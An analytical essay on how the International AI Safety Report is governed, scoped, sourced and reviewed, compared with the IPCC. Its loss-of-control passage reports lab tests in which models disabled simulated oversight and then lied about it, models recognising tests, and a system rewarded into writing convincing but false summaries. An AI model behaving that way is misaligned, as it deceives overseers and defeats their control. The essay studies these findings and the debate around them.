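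The more important difference is who decides which countries take part. A country that has ignored the IPCC for years can send a delegation to the next session without asking permission. To nominate someone to the Report's panel, a country such as Senegal needs the organisers to offer it a seat, and they have published no procedure for applying.

The IPCC's near-universal membership makes agreement harder, because its governments decide by consensus. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that their October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row that failed to settle both the budget and the timeline for the next assessment reports. In December they agreed on a 2027 budget but again put off a decision on the timeline.

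The need for speed is a reason to keep the Report's panel advisory, but only a weak reason to limit it to the countries that the UK invited in 2023. The IPCC gets stuck because its members have to agree before work can go ahead, and the Report's panel can't block work in this way. If 20 more countries joined, the secretariat would have more comments to collate and Bengio would have longer meetings to chair, but no new member could hold up publication.

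## What the report covers and what it leaves out

The Report covers only general-purpose AI. It deals with risks and ways to manage them but doesn't give a full account of benefits, and it makes no policy recommendations. The ban on recommendations is the only one of these limits in the UK government's rulebook (paragraph 11). Paragraph 4 calls for comprehensive coverage of the AI systems "determined to be in scope" but doesn't name any, so Bengio chooses them, with advice from the panel.

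It is unclear how much say other governments had in the rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the UK set the procedures unilaterally, but the UK government says the Chair and the panel agreed them. Both accounts could be partly right, since the panel may have approved a British draft without much chance to negotiate.

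### Which systems and effects count

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim report of 2024, cites limited time as the reason for its focus on general-purpose AI, where progress was fastest and the risks were less well understood. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep the same focus but no longer give limited time as a reason.

The limit excludes "narrow" AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones. Examples are software that screens job applicants, steers a car or recommends a medical treatment. Both early editions acknowledge that such systems can do serious harm, and leave topics such as autonomous weapons to unnamed "other fora".

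The boundary between general-purpose AI and other AI is not sharp. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, counts as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks within biology. A podcast host at CSIS, a Washington think tank, gave facial recognition as an example of what the 2026 edition leaves out. Stephen Casper, one of the edition's writers, replied that there was no hard line and that the team constantly had to decide where to draw it.

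Bengio and colleagues call AI's benefits "vast" but beyond the Report's scope, and concede that good policymaking has to weigh them against the risks. Pouget and colleagues point out that many governments care at least as much about the benefits as about the risks, and Ireland's panel member found the interim report's tone too negative.

### From thirteen risks to eight

In January 2025, the scope of future editions was still undecided. A year later, Bengio's team narrowed it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The table compares the sections on individual risks in the two full editions.

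| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
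| Malfunctions | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI research and development divide | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | No section |
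| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

The new section on autonomy covers topics such as emotional dependence on chatbots and people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. A footnote in the 2026 edition lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the team dropped. It doesn't mention the research divide between countries or market concentration, which also no longer have their own sections. The report still covers parts of these topics elsewhere. For instance, the chapter on risk management has a passage on what can go wrong when many services depend on the same few models.

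The dropped topics matter more to some governments than to others. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties AI safety in the global south to fair access to computing power and data, a subject close to that of the dropped section on the research divide. The minister also says the edition covers "concentration of power", but the nearest topic, market concentration, no longer has a section either.

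Bengio's foreword gives two reasons for narrowing the report: rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and doing so complements other work, including that of the UN Panel, which has a wider remit. The UN General Assembly had established that panel only six months earlier, so its view on bias or privacy was not yet available.

The definition of emerging risks doesn't fully explain which topics stayed. The 2025 edition lists scams, non-consensual sexual imagery, unreliable outputs, bias and privacy violations as well-established harms. The 2026 edition keeps the first three and drops bias and privacy. Its introduction counts harms from AI-generated media among the risks with robust evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a focus on issues that "remain particularly uncertain".

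The Bletchley Declaration matches the selection of topics somewhat better. According to the team's summary, governments at Bletchley treated misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier AI issues, and fairness and privacy as part of AI's broader impacts. But this distinction doesn't explain why the report kept labour markets. The team may well have had a good reason for each decision, but it has not published its reasons.

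### Whether the choice of scope is a policy judgement

Governments have limited money for research and a limited number of officials who understand AI. If the main international assessment has seven pages on biological and chemical weapons and no section on bias, ministers who rely on it will probably ask about weapons first, even if it makes no recommendations.

Pouget and colleagues call this "implicit prioritization". In August 2024, when the scope was wider than it is now, they already expected this approach to frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its most advanced risks. They think these countries may include much of the world, including low-income countries as well as China and France. They warn that the findings may not lead to much action without such countries' support.

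Another criticism came a week after the first full edition, in Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works on system safety, which treats safety as a property of machines, people and organisations acting together. On this view, studying an AI model alone cannot establish that it is safe. Dobbe objected that the edition went through its risks without considering how complete the list was or explaining how they were chosen. He also thought the edition's focus on technical fixes hindered a more comprehensive approach.

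The 2026 edition partly addresses the complaint about technical fixes. The chapter formerly called "Technical approaches to risk management" is now "Risk management" and has a new section on making society more resilient. Dobbe is among the edition's informal reviewers, though it isn't known whether his comments led to the change. Casper made a similar point on the CSIS podcast, saying that better safeguards eventually stop helping much because the remaining failures are human or institutional. But Dobbe's question about how the team chose its risks remains unanswered, and it matters more now that the list is shorter.

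Pouget and colleagues also make the case for a narrow remit. They doubt that any one organisation could produce a rigorous report on all of AI every year with governments' support. A wider scope would slow the work and give governments more to disagree about, and countries such as the UK and the United States might object that it diluted the discussion of risk. They therefore propose two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write an annual one on advanced AI alone.

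Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the paper, has also written for the interim report and both full editions. Scott Singer, another co-author, later joined the Report's writing group, and the name of Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, also appears in the 2025 secretariat. Their argument is therefore partly a defence by insiders, though that doesn't make it wrong. On the podcast, Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, defended the Report's focus in similar terms, saying that uncertainty is perhaps highest for frontier models and that the effects could be very severe.

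The narrower remit has more clearly made the Report shorter than it has deepened the coverage of the remaining risks. The 2025 edition covers 13 risks in 87 pages, about 6.7 pages each, and the 2026 edition covers eight in 51 pages, about 6.4 each. Cyberattacks get seven pages in both, while loss of control went from ten pages to eight. Page counts are a crude measure of depth, since a page may hold more words in one edition than in the other. The team may also have used the time it saved to add new material, such as forecasts.

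Dividing the work between two bodies is sensible, but it doesn't make the choice of topics neutral, because someone still has to decide which risks go into a report written for the next summit and which are left to a slower process.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. The report cites academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year, as an example of how fast a problem can develop.

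The 2026 report describes the danger of acting early as more severe than the 2025 report did. The 2025 report said early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 report said they might be "ineffective or even harmful", and that governments might get stuck with them. Gregory Allen, the host of the CSIS podcast, gave the example of the Iraq war, before which the American government warned about weapons of mass destruction and acted early on intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

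The framing presents a drawback to each choice, so it doesn't obviously favour either side. But it tends to imply that missing evidence will appear later. Someone who thinks a risk is small may instead count several years without clear harm as evidence for that view.

It also points towards policies that produce more evidence. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues suggest that early warning systems may reduce the dilemma, and so may frameworks that require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Clare said on the podcast that his fellow lead writer, Carina Prunkl, would insist that it is not really a dilemma, because governments can respond by generating better evidence. He sees the Report as one way to do that.

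The 2026 edition also uses the dilemma to justify its scope. Bengio and colleagues write that they focus on emerging risks because the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited.

### Where description becomes advice

Paragraph 11 requires the Report to be neutral on policy issues and rules out policy recommendations of any kind. The 2025 and 2026 editions state a slightly weaker rule, that they do not recommend "specific" policies. This leaves room for general advice, and the passage on risk management in the 2026 edition's summary comes close to giving some.

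Much of the passage is descriptive. For example, it says that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also says that developers can make AI systems more robust by combining several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. Researchers can test this causal claim, and a reader can accept it without wanting any government to act on it.

The heading above the passage goes further: "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management". It singles out one approach as better, and neither the heading nor the text below it mentions the drawbacks of layering. The 2025 summary made much the same point but added that layers of defence "can introduce costs and delays". A minister could use the 2025 version to argue for or against requiring several safeguards, but the 2026 version supplies only the argument in favour. The 2026 version is still not literally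 a recommendation, but a description of options should give readers the information they would need to reject one.

The chapter behind the summary is more careful. One section discusses "market failures", economists' term for cases where companies left to themselves produce a worse result for society than they could. Identifying such failures is often a first step in arguing for government action, but the section also covers the drawbacks of international coordination, such as less national sovereignty and less room to experiment with regulation. The next section is explicitly presented as descriptive, with policy recommendations outside its scope.

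The ban applies only to the text, so the writers can give advice elsewhere. When Allen asked for personal views on policy, Clare suggested that governments build up their own expertise, invest in better tests of AI systems, consider transparency requirements and prepare society for AI's effects. Each suggestion addresses a problem the Report describes, so a reader could have inferred most of them from the chapter.

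### How the IPCC settles its scope

The ban on recommendations follows the IPCC's example. When the UK government announced the Report's guiding principles, it said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. The IPCC's rule is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. According to Pouget and colleagues, such a rule protects an assessment's scientific credibility and helps keep it out of international politics.

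Experts draft an outline of each IPCC report, and the member governments agree to it before the authors start writing. The UN-backed panel on biodiversity, IPBES, also involves its member states in deciding an assessment's objectives, scope and outline. Under this kind of system, a government that wanted a chapter on AI's use of energy and water could argue for one in a meeting, and others would have to respond. A member of the International AI Safety Report's panel can also suggest one, but Bengio decides whether to include it.

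Giving governments this power also lets them keep out topics they find awkward, and it takes time. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, by which point most findings about a particular AI model would be obsolete. Pouget and colleagues suggest a compromise for the annual report on advanced AI, in which policymakers might endorse the questions while independent academics keep control of the text. Bengio could also publish whom he consulted, which topics they proposed and why he left some out, which would make the choice of scope easier to judge without giving governments new power.

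## Which evidence counts and how drafts are reviewed

Once Bengio has settled the scope, the writers decide which research to rely on. Much of the important work on AI has not been through peer review, in which a journal or conference has other specialists check a paper before publishing it. Under paragraph 9 of the UK government's rulebook, the writers may use such work because the field moves quickly, but they should be "rigorous in citing only high-quality sources". The rulebook doesn't define "high-quality". The writers should also be open about their sources (paragraph 7) and acknowledge the limits of the evidence (paragraph 10).

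### What makes a source good enough

The interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, defined a high-quality source by six criteria. Such a source makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature and interprets it accurately, discusses possible objections in good faith, explains its methods and why they were chosen, is clear about their limitations, and has been influential among scientists. The first five criteria concern a paper's content rather than where it appeared, so a careful preprint (a paper posted online without waiting for peer review) can meet them, and publication in a journal doesn't guarantee that a paper will.

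The January 2025 edition kept the same six items but called them "indicators", a looser word. The introduction to the 2026 edition has neither the list nor the promise to cite only high-quality sources. It says the report draws on a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence, but doesn't explain why the list was dropped.

Dropping the list probably made little practical difference, because the writers could never have applied it strictly. The interim report cites the user documentation of Midjourney, an image generator, which is not an original contribution to science. It also cites many survey papers, whose purpose is to summarise other people's work. Judging sources by their influence also works badly in a field where a result can matter to governments before anyone has had time to cite it. The list also left open how many of the six criteria a source had to meet and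 who would check.

A better rule would match the standard of evidence to the claim. A company's web page is enough to show that the company sells an image generator, but not that the generator is safe. The writers may well follow such a rule already, but they have not said so.

The IPCC also uses some material that has not been peer-reviewed, though most of its sources have. An annex to its rules sets out a procedure for using literature (IPCC, 2018), and an earlier version of the rules had an annex specifically for unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources. The Report's equivalent is three short sentences in paragraph 9.

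Both bodies also set a closing date for evidence. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC (2021) required journals to have accepted a paper roughly one to three months before the authors completed the final draft. The Report's writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024 for the first full edition, about eight weeks before publication, and before December 2025 for the second, about nine weeks before. Journal reviewers have normally read even the newest papers that meet the IPCC's deadline, but a preprint that just meets the Report's deadline may have had no outside readers.

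The 2026 edition cites at least one source published after the deadline, a technical report on the V3.2 model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek posted in early December 2025. This is harmless because the edition cites the report only as an example of a language system, but probably few of the reviewers saw anything the writers added so late.

### The asterisk

Companies build the leading AI models and publish much of the research on them. The Report's writers cite this research but mark it with an asterisk, both in the list of references and beside the reference number in the text, so readers can see that a claim draws on company research without checking the list. In the 2026 edition, the asterisk marks papers that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one.

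The table sorts the first 186 references in that edition, all from its opening chapter on what general-purpose AI is and can do.

| Kind of source | References | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 89 | 39 |
| Journal and conference papers | 52 | 0 |
| Company documents, institutes' reports, websites and other | 45 | 29 |
| Total | 186 | 68 |

Nearly half of these references are to preprints, and just over a quarter are to journals or conference proceedings. These figures somewhat overstate how much of the evidence is unreviewed, because the writers sometimes cite the preprint of a paper that a conference later accepted. Even so, a rule that allowed only peer-reviewed work would have excluded most of the chapter's sources.

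About 37% of the chapter's references have an asterisk. Many of these come from a single table of example systems, where 31 of the 39 sources are marked. This is expected, because the developer is usually the obvious source for what a product is. Among the other 147 references, 25% are marked. Company sources are most likely to be useful in this chapter, so the figure may not hold for the chapters on risks and risk management.

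The zero in the table looks wrong, because at least seven of the 52 journal and conference papers have mostly company authors and should have an asterisk under the edition's own definition. They include "Attention Is All You Need", in which Google researchers introduced the design behind most current models, and OpenAI's paper on training models with human feedback. Adding the seven would raise the overall share to 40%. Some papers also have an asterisk by mistake. Octo, which describes a robotics model, has one although most of its authors were at universities.

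This is probably because the writers kept marking references by the interim report's rule, which considered who the authors worked for only when the source was a preprint. The 2026 definition has no such limit. One paper on image recognition by Google researchers has no asterisk in the interim report, which cites the conference version, but has one in the 2026 edition, which cites the preprint. The authors are the same, so the mark partly depends on which version the writers cited.

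An asterisk indicates a paper's origin, not its quality. Some marked papers are unflattering to the industry, such as one by Apple researchers on the limits of language models' mathematical reasoning. The asterisk also doesn't indicate funding, so a university paper that an AI company paid for doesn't get one.

The dependence on companies matters more for evidence about risk than for lists of products. The evidence for two of the developments at the front of the 2026 edition comes largely from developers' own accounts. One is that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks, for which the edition cites companies' security analyses. The other is that several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see the company's records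 of who misused it, and they often can't repeat the pre-release tests.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described an "information gap" that arises because AI companies keep some information private, and noted that the companies cite both commercial and safety reasons for doing so. Leaving out company sources would therefore remove information from the Report without improving its evidence. But companies also choose what to publish, and marking their sources with an asterisk doesn't alert readers to test results that were never released.

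### The path of a draft

Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition. They were presumably the 71 "informal reviewers" whom Bengio and colleagues thank, including the labour economist David Autor. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups later received the consolidated draft, and the writers used comments "where appropriate".

This order is sensible because specialists can correct a section on a topic such as cyberattacks while it is still easy to rewrite, and later readers can check whether the whole draft is coherent.

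It is harder to tell how thorough the review was. Bengio's team has not published how long reviewers had, how many comments they sent or whether each of them read the whole draft, so a named organisation may have commented at length or hardly at all. The list of informal reviewers also omits their employers, so readers can't tell from it which reviewers work for companies, although the edition marks the company papers it cites with an asterisk. Two of the listed reviewers, Allan Dafoe and James Manyika, co-wrote Google DeepMind papers marked this way.

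### Letting the companies in

Companies had no formal part in reviewing the interim report. In a closing note, Bengio wrote that the team had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". The exclusion was incomplete, because the advisory panel already had a member from Sony. In the same note, Bengio pointed out that companies had driven most of the recent advances and also researched risks, and he invited them and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition.

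| Edition | Companies | Civil society organisations | Individuals thanked by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 0 | 4, all British | 3 |
| First full report, January 2025 | 14 | 19 | 6 |
| Second full report, February 2026 | 18 | 30 | 71 |

The columns follow the Report's own categories but omit the UK's AI Safety Institute, which also commented on the interim report, because it is a government body. The categories are a little loose. For example, the civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

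Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the first edition, but no Chinese company is listed as a reviewer of the second, even though that edition's table of example systems includes at least seven models from Chinese companies. Chinese developers may therefore have missed a chance to correct errors in the 2026 edition. The lists show only who took part, so these companies may have been invited and declined.

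It is also unclear how the organisers found their reviewers. The panel's members may have suggested some of them. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations that contributed to the second Key Update, and all four also reviewed the 2026 edition. The 2026 list also includes two organisations from Israel and one from New Zealand, which both have seats on the panel. Asking members for suggestions would be a reasonable way to reach people outside the usual circles in London and San Francisco, but organisations in countries without a seat would be less likely to be asked.

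The report cites research by AI companies, which it marks with asterisks, and this is a reason to have companies review drafts. If a writer misreads a developer's account of its own safety tests, the developer is the most likely to notice. Companies may also be the first to know that a finding is out of date. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that feedback from industry and civil society had made the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been".

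The case against company reviewers is the one Bengio gave in 2024, and nothing has happened since to weaken it. A developer gains if the Report describes its safeguards a little more generously, and it can achieve this without saying anything false. It can correct every mistake that makes it look bad and keep quiet about the ones that make it look good. The writers would be right to accept each correction, because each makes the text more accurate, but the text as a whole would end up more favourable to the company. Companies' interests also differ. Advai, a British firm that reviewed both full editions, sells AI testing and would benefit if governments concluded that AI systems need more of it.

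Admitting companies as reviewers was probably right. They can't vote on the text, they are outnumbered, and without them the writers would be relying on company documents without giving the companies a chance to point out misreadings. But the organisers have described the arrangement badly. On its page about the 2025 edition, the UK government denied that industry had any influence over the content, then in the next sentence praised the "valuable input" of industry leaders. It added that Bengio and the writers had included feedback "where needed". Feedback that changes the text is a form of influence, so the government presumably meant that no company could insist on a change, which is a weaker but more believable claim.

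Tech Policy Press argues that a body like the UN Panel has to be independent of both industry and states, and that the Panel's documents address neither kind of independence. The Report's organisers have at least addressed independence from industry, by keeping companies out of the writing and naming those that commented, but it is still unclear what those companies asked for.

### What IPCC readers can check

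Experts and governments review an IPCC report in three stages. Under an older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the summary. The expert review normally lasts eight weeks and never less than six. Anyone who claims relevant expertise can take part without an invitation. Experts who criticised the first draft can check whether the second addresses their criticisms. The companies and civil society groups that review the International AI Safety Report seem to see only one draft.

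The IPCC (2024) counted 78,007 review comments on the physical science volume of its sixth assessment: 23,462 on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the final government review. The authors have to respond to all of them.

According to the IPCC (2024), each of its chapters also has two to four review editors, who take no part in drafting and attend the meetings where the authors work through the comments. Their duties include ensuring that substantive comments get proper consideration and that the text reflects genuine controversies, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies. The Report has no such role. The people who decide whether a criticism of a section is "appropriate" include those who wrote it. Bengio can overrule them, but he is also responsible for the text.

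This would be fairly easy to fix. With three chapters, the Report would need between six and twelve review editors at the IPCC's ratio, and it already has 24 senior advisers. Some of them could take on the job if they stopped advising on the drafting. Bengio appoints the advisers, so they would not be fully independent of him, but they would at least not be checking drafts they had advised on.

When the IPCC publishes a final report, it also publishes the first and second drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' answers. It keeps the drafts private until then because they are unfinished and may contain errors. For example, in the comments on the second draft of the physical science volume, the reviewer Torbjorn Tornqvist asks what became of a section he had commented on in the first round. The authors reply that it was out of scope for the chapter and that they passed the material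 to the working group on climate impacts, but can't say whether that group used it. Readers can't look up a similar answer about the sections on bias and privacy that the International AI Safety Report dropped in 2026.

Outsiders can also use the public record of comments to look for bias. Political scientists who studied comments on the summary of the latest IPCC report on cutting emissions found that authors were more likely to accept comments from their own country's government.

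No review comments or replies appear to have been published for any edition of the Report, and the 2026 edition's account of the process doesn't mention any. Readers therefore can't find out whether the writers accepted companies' comments more often than those of civil society groups, whether a developer asked for a softer passage about its own model, or whether a reviewer spotted a mistake that the writers left in. The statement that the team used feedback "where appropriate" doesn't show how carefully they considered it.

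Answering every comment publicly would take time that the Report's small team may not have, though the job would be much smaller than the IPCC's. The panel, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups together made up 104 readers of the 2026 draft. If each sent 50 comments, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be 5,200, about a fifteenth of the number the IPCC had to answer for one volume.

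Some reviewers might also be less frank if they knew their comments would become public. This is a serious concern with officials on the panel and academics who criticise a colleague's work. It is less serious with companies, which have the resources to defend their comments and whose comments raise the most suspicion. Bengio's team could start by publishing only the companies' comments, with a line on what the writers did about each.

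## How disagreement among experts is recorded

Bengio's team doesn't publish review comments, so readers can learn about disagreement only from the finished text. The UK government's rulebook provides two ways to record it there. Paragraph 8 tells the writers to describe disputes in the wider expert community, and paragraphs 31 to 33 let members of the advisory panel have their own objections printed. A reader could therefore find a careful account of what researchers think about a risk without learning that a panel member objected to the page containing it.

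### Objections from the panel

Bengio and the secretariat first try to bring the panel's members to a consensus on the content. If meetings don't produce one, Bengio decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim report of May 2024, has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member. In the first, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". The report acknowledged that the future of AI is not predetermined, but Seoighe thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers.

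In the second entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to include an assessment of how generative AI affects society, for example in education, democratic processes and the spread of information, covering regulation as well as technical solutions. Seoighe also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments and how they can reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys a system, and called its absence a significant omission.

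Neither entry records disagreement with a finding about AI, which is mildly reassuring because all 32 members had the chance to object. But a member who disagreed with a particular claim would more likely have commented on the draft, and those comments are not public.

The objections had little visible effect. The opening page of the January 2025 edition adds that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, which may be a reply to the complaint about tone. However, it also contains the sentence "The stakes are high" twice, compared with once on the interim report's opening page. The 2025 table of contents lists no section on education or human rights assessments, and the 2026 edition leaves human rights mainly to other assessments.

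Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" page in its table of contents. An objection could be in a footnote instead, but neither edition has such a footnote in its sections on loss of control, where one would most expect an objection.

The lack of a page recording objections doesn't mean that everyone agreed. The contributors to the 2025 edition, who include the panel, write at the front that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The writers may have changed the passages that members objected to, which would be the best explanation. Members may also have lost an argument and chosen not to pursue it. Some are civil servants, who may not have wanted an objection printed beside their country's name.

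It is also possible that nobody offered members the option for the 2026 edition, because the rules on disputes, as written, covered only the first two publications. The United States declined to back that edition and had no panel member left who could have used the option.

The lack of recorded dissent is more informative for the January 2025 report, when the rule on differing views still applied. If members could register dissent, probably none of them thought the text so flawed that they had to distance themselves from it in print. Bengio's team could remove the doubt about whether they had this option by stating that members had the chance to register a differing view and that none did.

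### Disputes in the wider field

Under paragraph 8, the writers should state where experts agree, acknowledge where and why they disagree, and present the debate objectively. Knowing why experts disagree is especially useful to officials, who can then watch for the developments on which a dispute depends.

In its section on labour markets, the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that some economists predict modest effects, while others expect wages and employment to fall significantly if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

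The International AI Safety Report includes findings that seem to conflict. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Both results can be true, since a fall among these workers need not show up in total employment. A labour ministry that reads the section would know to track employment in this group separately from the total.

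### Loss of control in three editions

Loss of control is a harder case because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count. The term means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction, while others find the idea far-fetched. The table compares how the three main publications present the dispute.

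| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Implausible; likely; low likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely; modest likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention |
| What the dispute turns on | Whether capable AI agents arrive in the medium term, and whether safeguards arrive in time | Whether AI systems will be able to undermine control, and whether they would do so | Capabilities, the tendency to use them harmfully, and where people deploy the systems |
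| Evidence for concern | Published scenarios, a statement signed by several hundred researchers, mathematical models | Tests of OpenAI's o1 model, observed misbehaviour, mathematical models | Laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight or recognised that they were under test |
| Evidence against | Two critiques of progress in AI, doubts about the mathematical models | Human feedback has reduced some misbehaviour; the mathematical models make a false assumption | Models failed at long tasks and showed the behaviours mainly in laboratories; four papers on sceptical views |
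| What would help settle it | An agreed method for estimating the likelihood | More tests, analysis of threats, more realistic mathematical models | Detailed threat modelling, estimates of uncertainty, agreed thresholds |

The middle position on loss of control was that it is a "low-likelihood" risk in the 2024 report and a "modest-likelihood" one in the 2025 report. The 2026 section summary no longer includes a separate group that considers loss of control likely. Researchers' opinions may have shifted, or the writers may have preferred different words. The definition also changed. In 2025, loss of control meant that there was "no clear path" to regaining it, and in 2026 it meant that regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. The sections don't explain these changes, so a reader cannot tell whether experts became more worried.

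The explanation of why experts disagree did improve. The 2024 report described the dispute as mostly about timing. The 2025 report separated whether future AI systems could undermine human control from whether they would. The 2026 report added the question of whether people will deploy such systems with the access and permissions they would need to do harm. These distinctions matter because two people may consider the risk small for different reasons. One may doubt that AI will ever be capable enough, while the other expects companies to keep capable systems away from power grids. A worrying test result should change the first person's mind but not necessarily the second's.

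The 2025 edition has the fullest discussion of whether AI systems would undermine control. One argument for concern is that people train a system by rewarding outputs they like, and they sometimes misjudge those outputs. In one study, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to produce summaries that were more convincing but increasingly false, often with invented quotations. This problem could get worse, because people will probably find AI's work harder to judge as it takes on more complex tasks.

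Another argument is mathematical. A system is more likely to achieve most goals if nobody can interfere with it. In some models, a sufficiently capable system that acquired the wrong goal in training would therefore tend to evade its overseers, even if the goal itself were harmless.

Bengio and colleagues also give the replies. Human feedback has so far greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour, such as offensive outputs, and researchers are developing ways for AI to help people give better feedback. Some key mathematical models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training. Many also rely on the idea of an AI system's "goals", which researchers cannot directly observe. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether keeping AI systems in line with people's intentions gets easier or harder as the systems improve. The edition lists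 this question among its evidence gaps, and experiments could at least narrow the disagreement.

The editions are weaker at showing who holds which view. The interim report cites Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) for the claim that there had been little progress towards the kind of AI that others fear. Both came out before ChatGPT, so neither could be good evidence about progress up to 2024. The papers it cites for the more worried side are all from 2023. In the 2025 edition, the sentence that sets out the three positions has no sources.

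The 2026 edition cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible, including an article by Bengio, and four for the view that they are not. But two of those four study sceptical arguments rather than make them. One is a survey of "AI risk skepticism" co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, one of the field's best-known pessimists. The other is a philosophical analysis co-written by Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the edition. *AI as Normal Technology*, a sceptical essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who also contributed to the edition, is cited for the point that organisations take years to adapt to new technology. It doesn't appear in the section on loss of control.

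A criticism of the laboratory evidence gets similarly little space. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into anecdotes. The criticism bears directly on evidence the section uses, such as a test in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The section cites the paper only to support a sentence about the need for more rigorous methods.

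The section does include many of the sceptics' factual points. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers saw these behaviours in specific laboratory settings, that the models typically failed in basic ways or got caught, and that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. They also cite two surveys of experts but give no figures from them in the section, so readers can't tell whether "some" and "others" are two equal camps or a large majority and a few dissenters.

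The lists of missing evidence include kinds of research but not the results that would matter. It would help to specify which test result should make a sceptic more concerned, or how many years without such a result should make everyone else less concerned.

### The IPCC's scales for certainty

Disagreement among experts is hard to record partly because their vocabulary is imprecise. A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably call it either "plausible" or "implausible". The IPCC addresses this problem with calibrated language, a set of fixed terms for certainty that its authors share.

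One set of terms expresses confidence, in five levels from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. These levels are not probabilities. When authors can estimate a probability, they use a separate set of likelihood terms, in which "likely" means a chance of 66–100% and "unlikely" means 0–33%.

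Unlike the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report does not assign fixed probabilities to words such as "likely" and "unlikely". Few readers could say what probability its term "modest-likelihood" stands for.

A sentence from the 2025 edition shows what a scale might change. Bengio and colleagues write that, unless AI progress is extremely rapid, AI systems are "unlikely" to develop the capabilities needed for loss of control in the next several years. In the IPCC's terms, with an invented date and confidence level, this might become:

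> If progress in general-purpose AI is not extremely rapid, AI systems are *unlikely* (0–33%) to develop the capabilities needed for loss of control by 2030 (*low confidence*; limited evidence, low agreement).

The new version has a deadline, so if progress stays below "extremely rapid", someone can check in 2030 whether the capabilities appeared. It also rates the chance of the event separately from the quality of the evidence, which the original sentence doesn't mention. If every edition used the same terms, readers would know whether the change from "low" to "modest" meant anything.

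But the range of 0–33% includes both 1% and 30%, which could justify very different policies. Nothing in the original sentence supports an upper limit of 33% rather than 20%. A newspaper might also print the number and drop the condition about the speed of progress. An IPCC author with so little confidence would probably not give a likelihood.

A single number is especially misleading when experts fall into separate camps. If half put the chance of an event at 1% and the other half at 60%, the average is about 30%, an estimate none of them gave.

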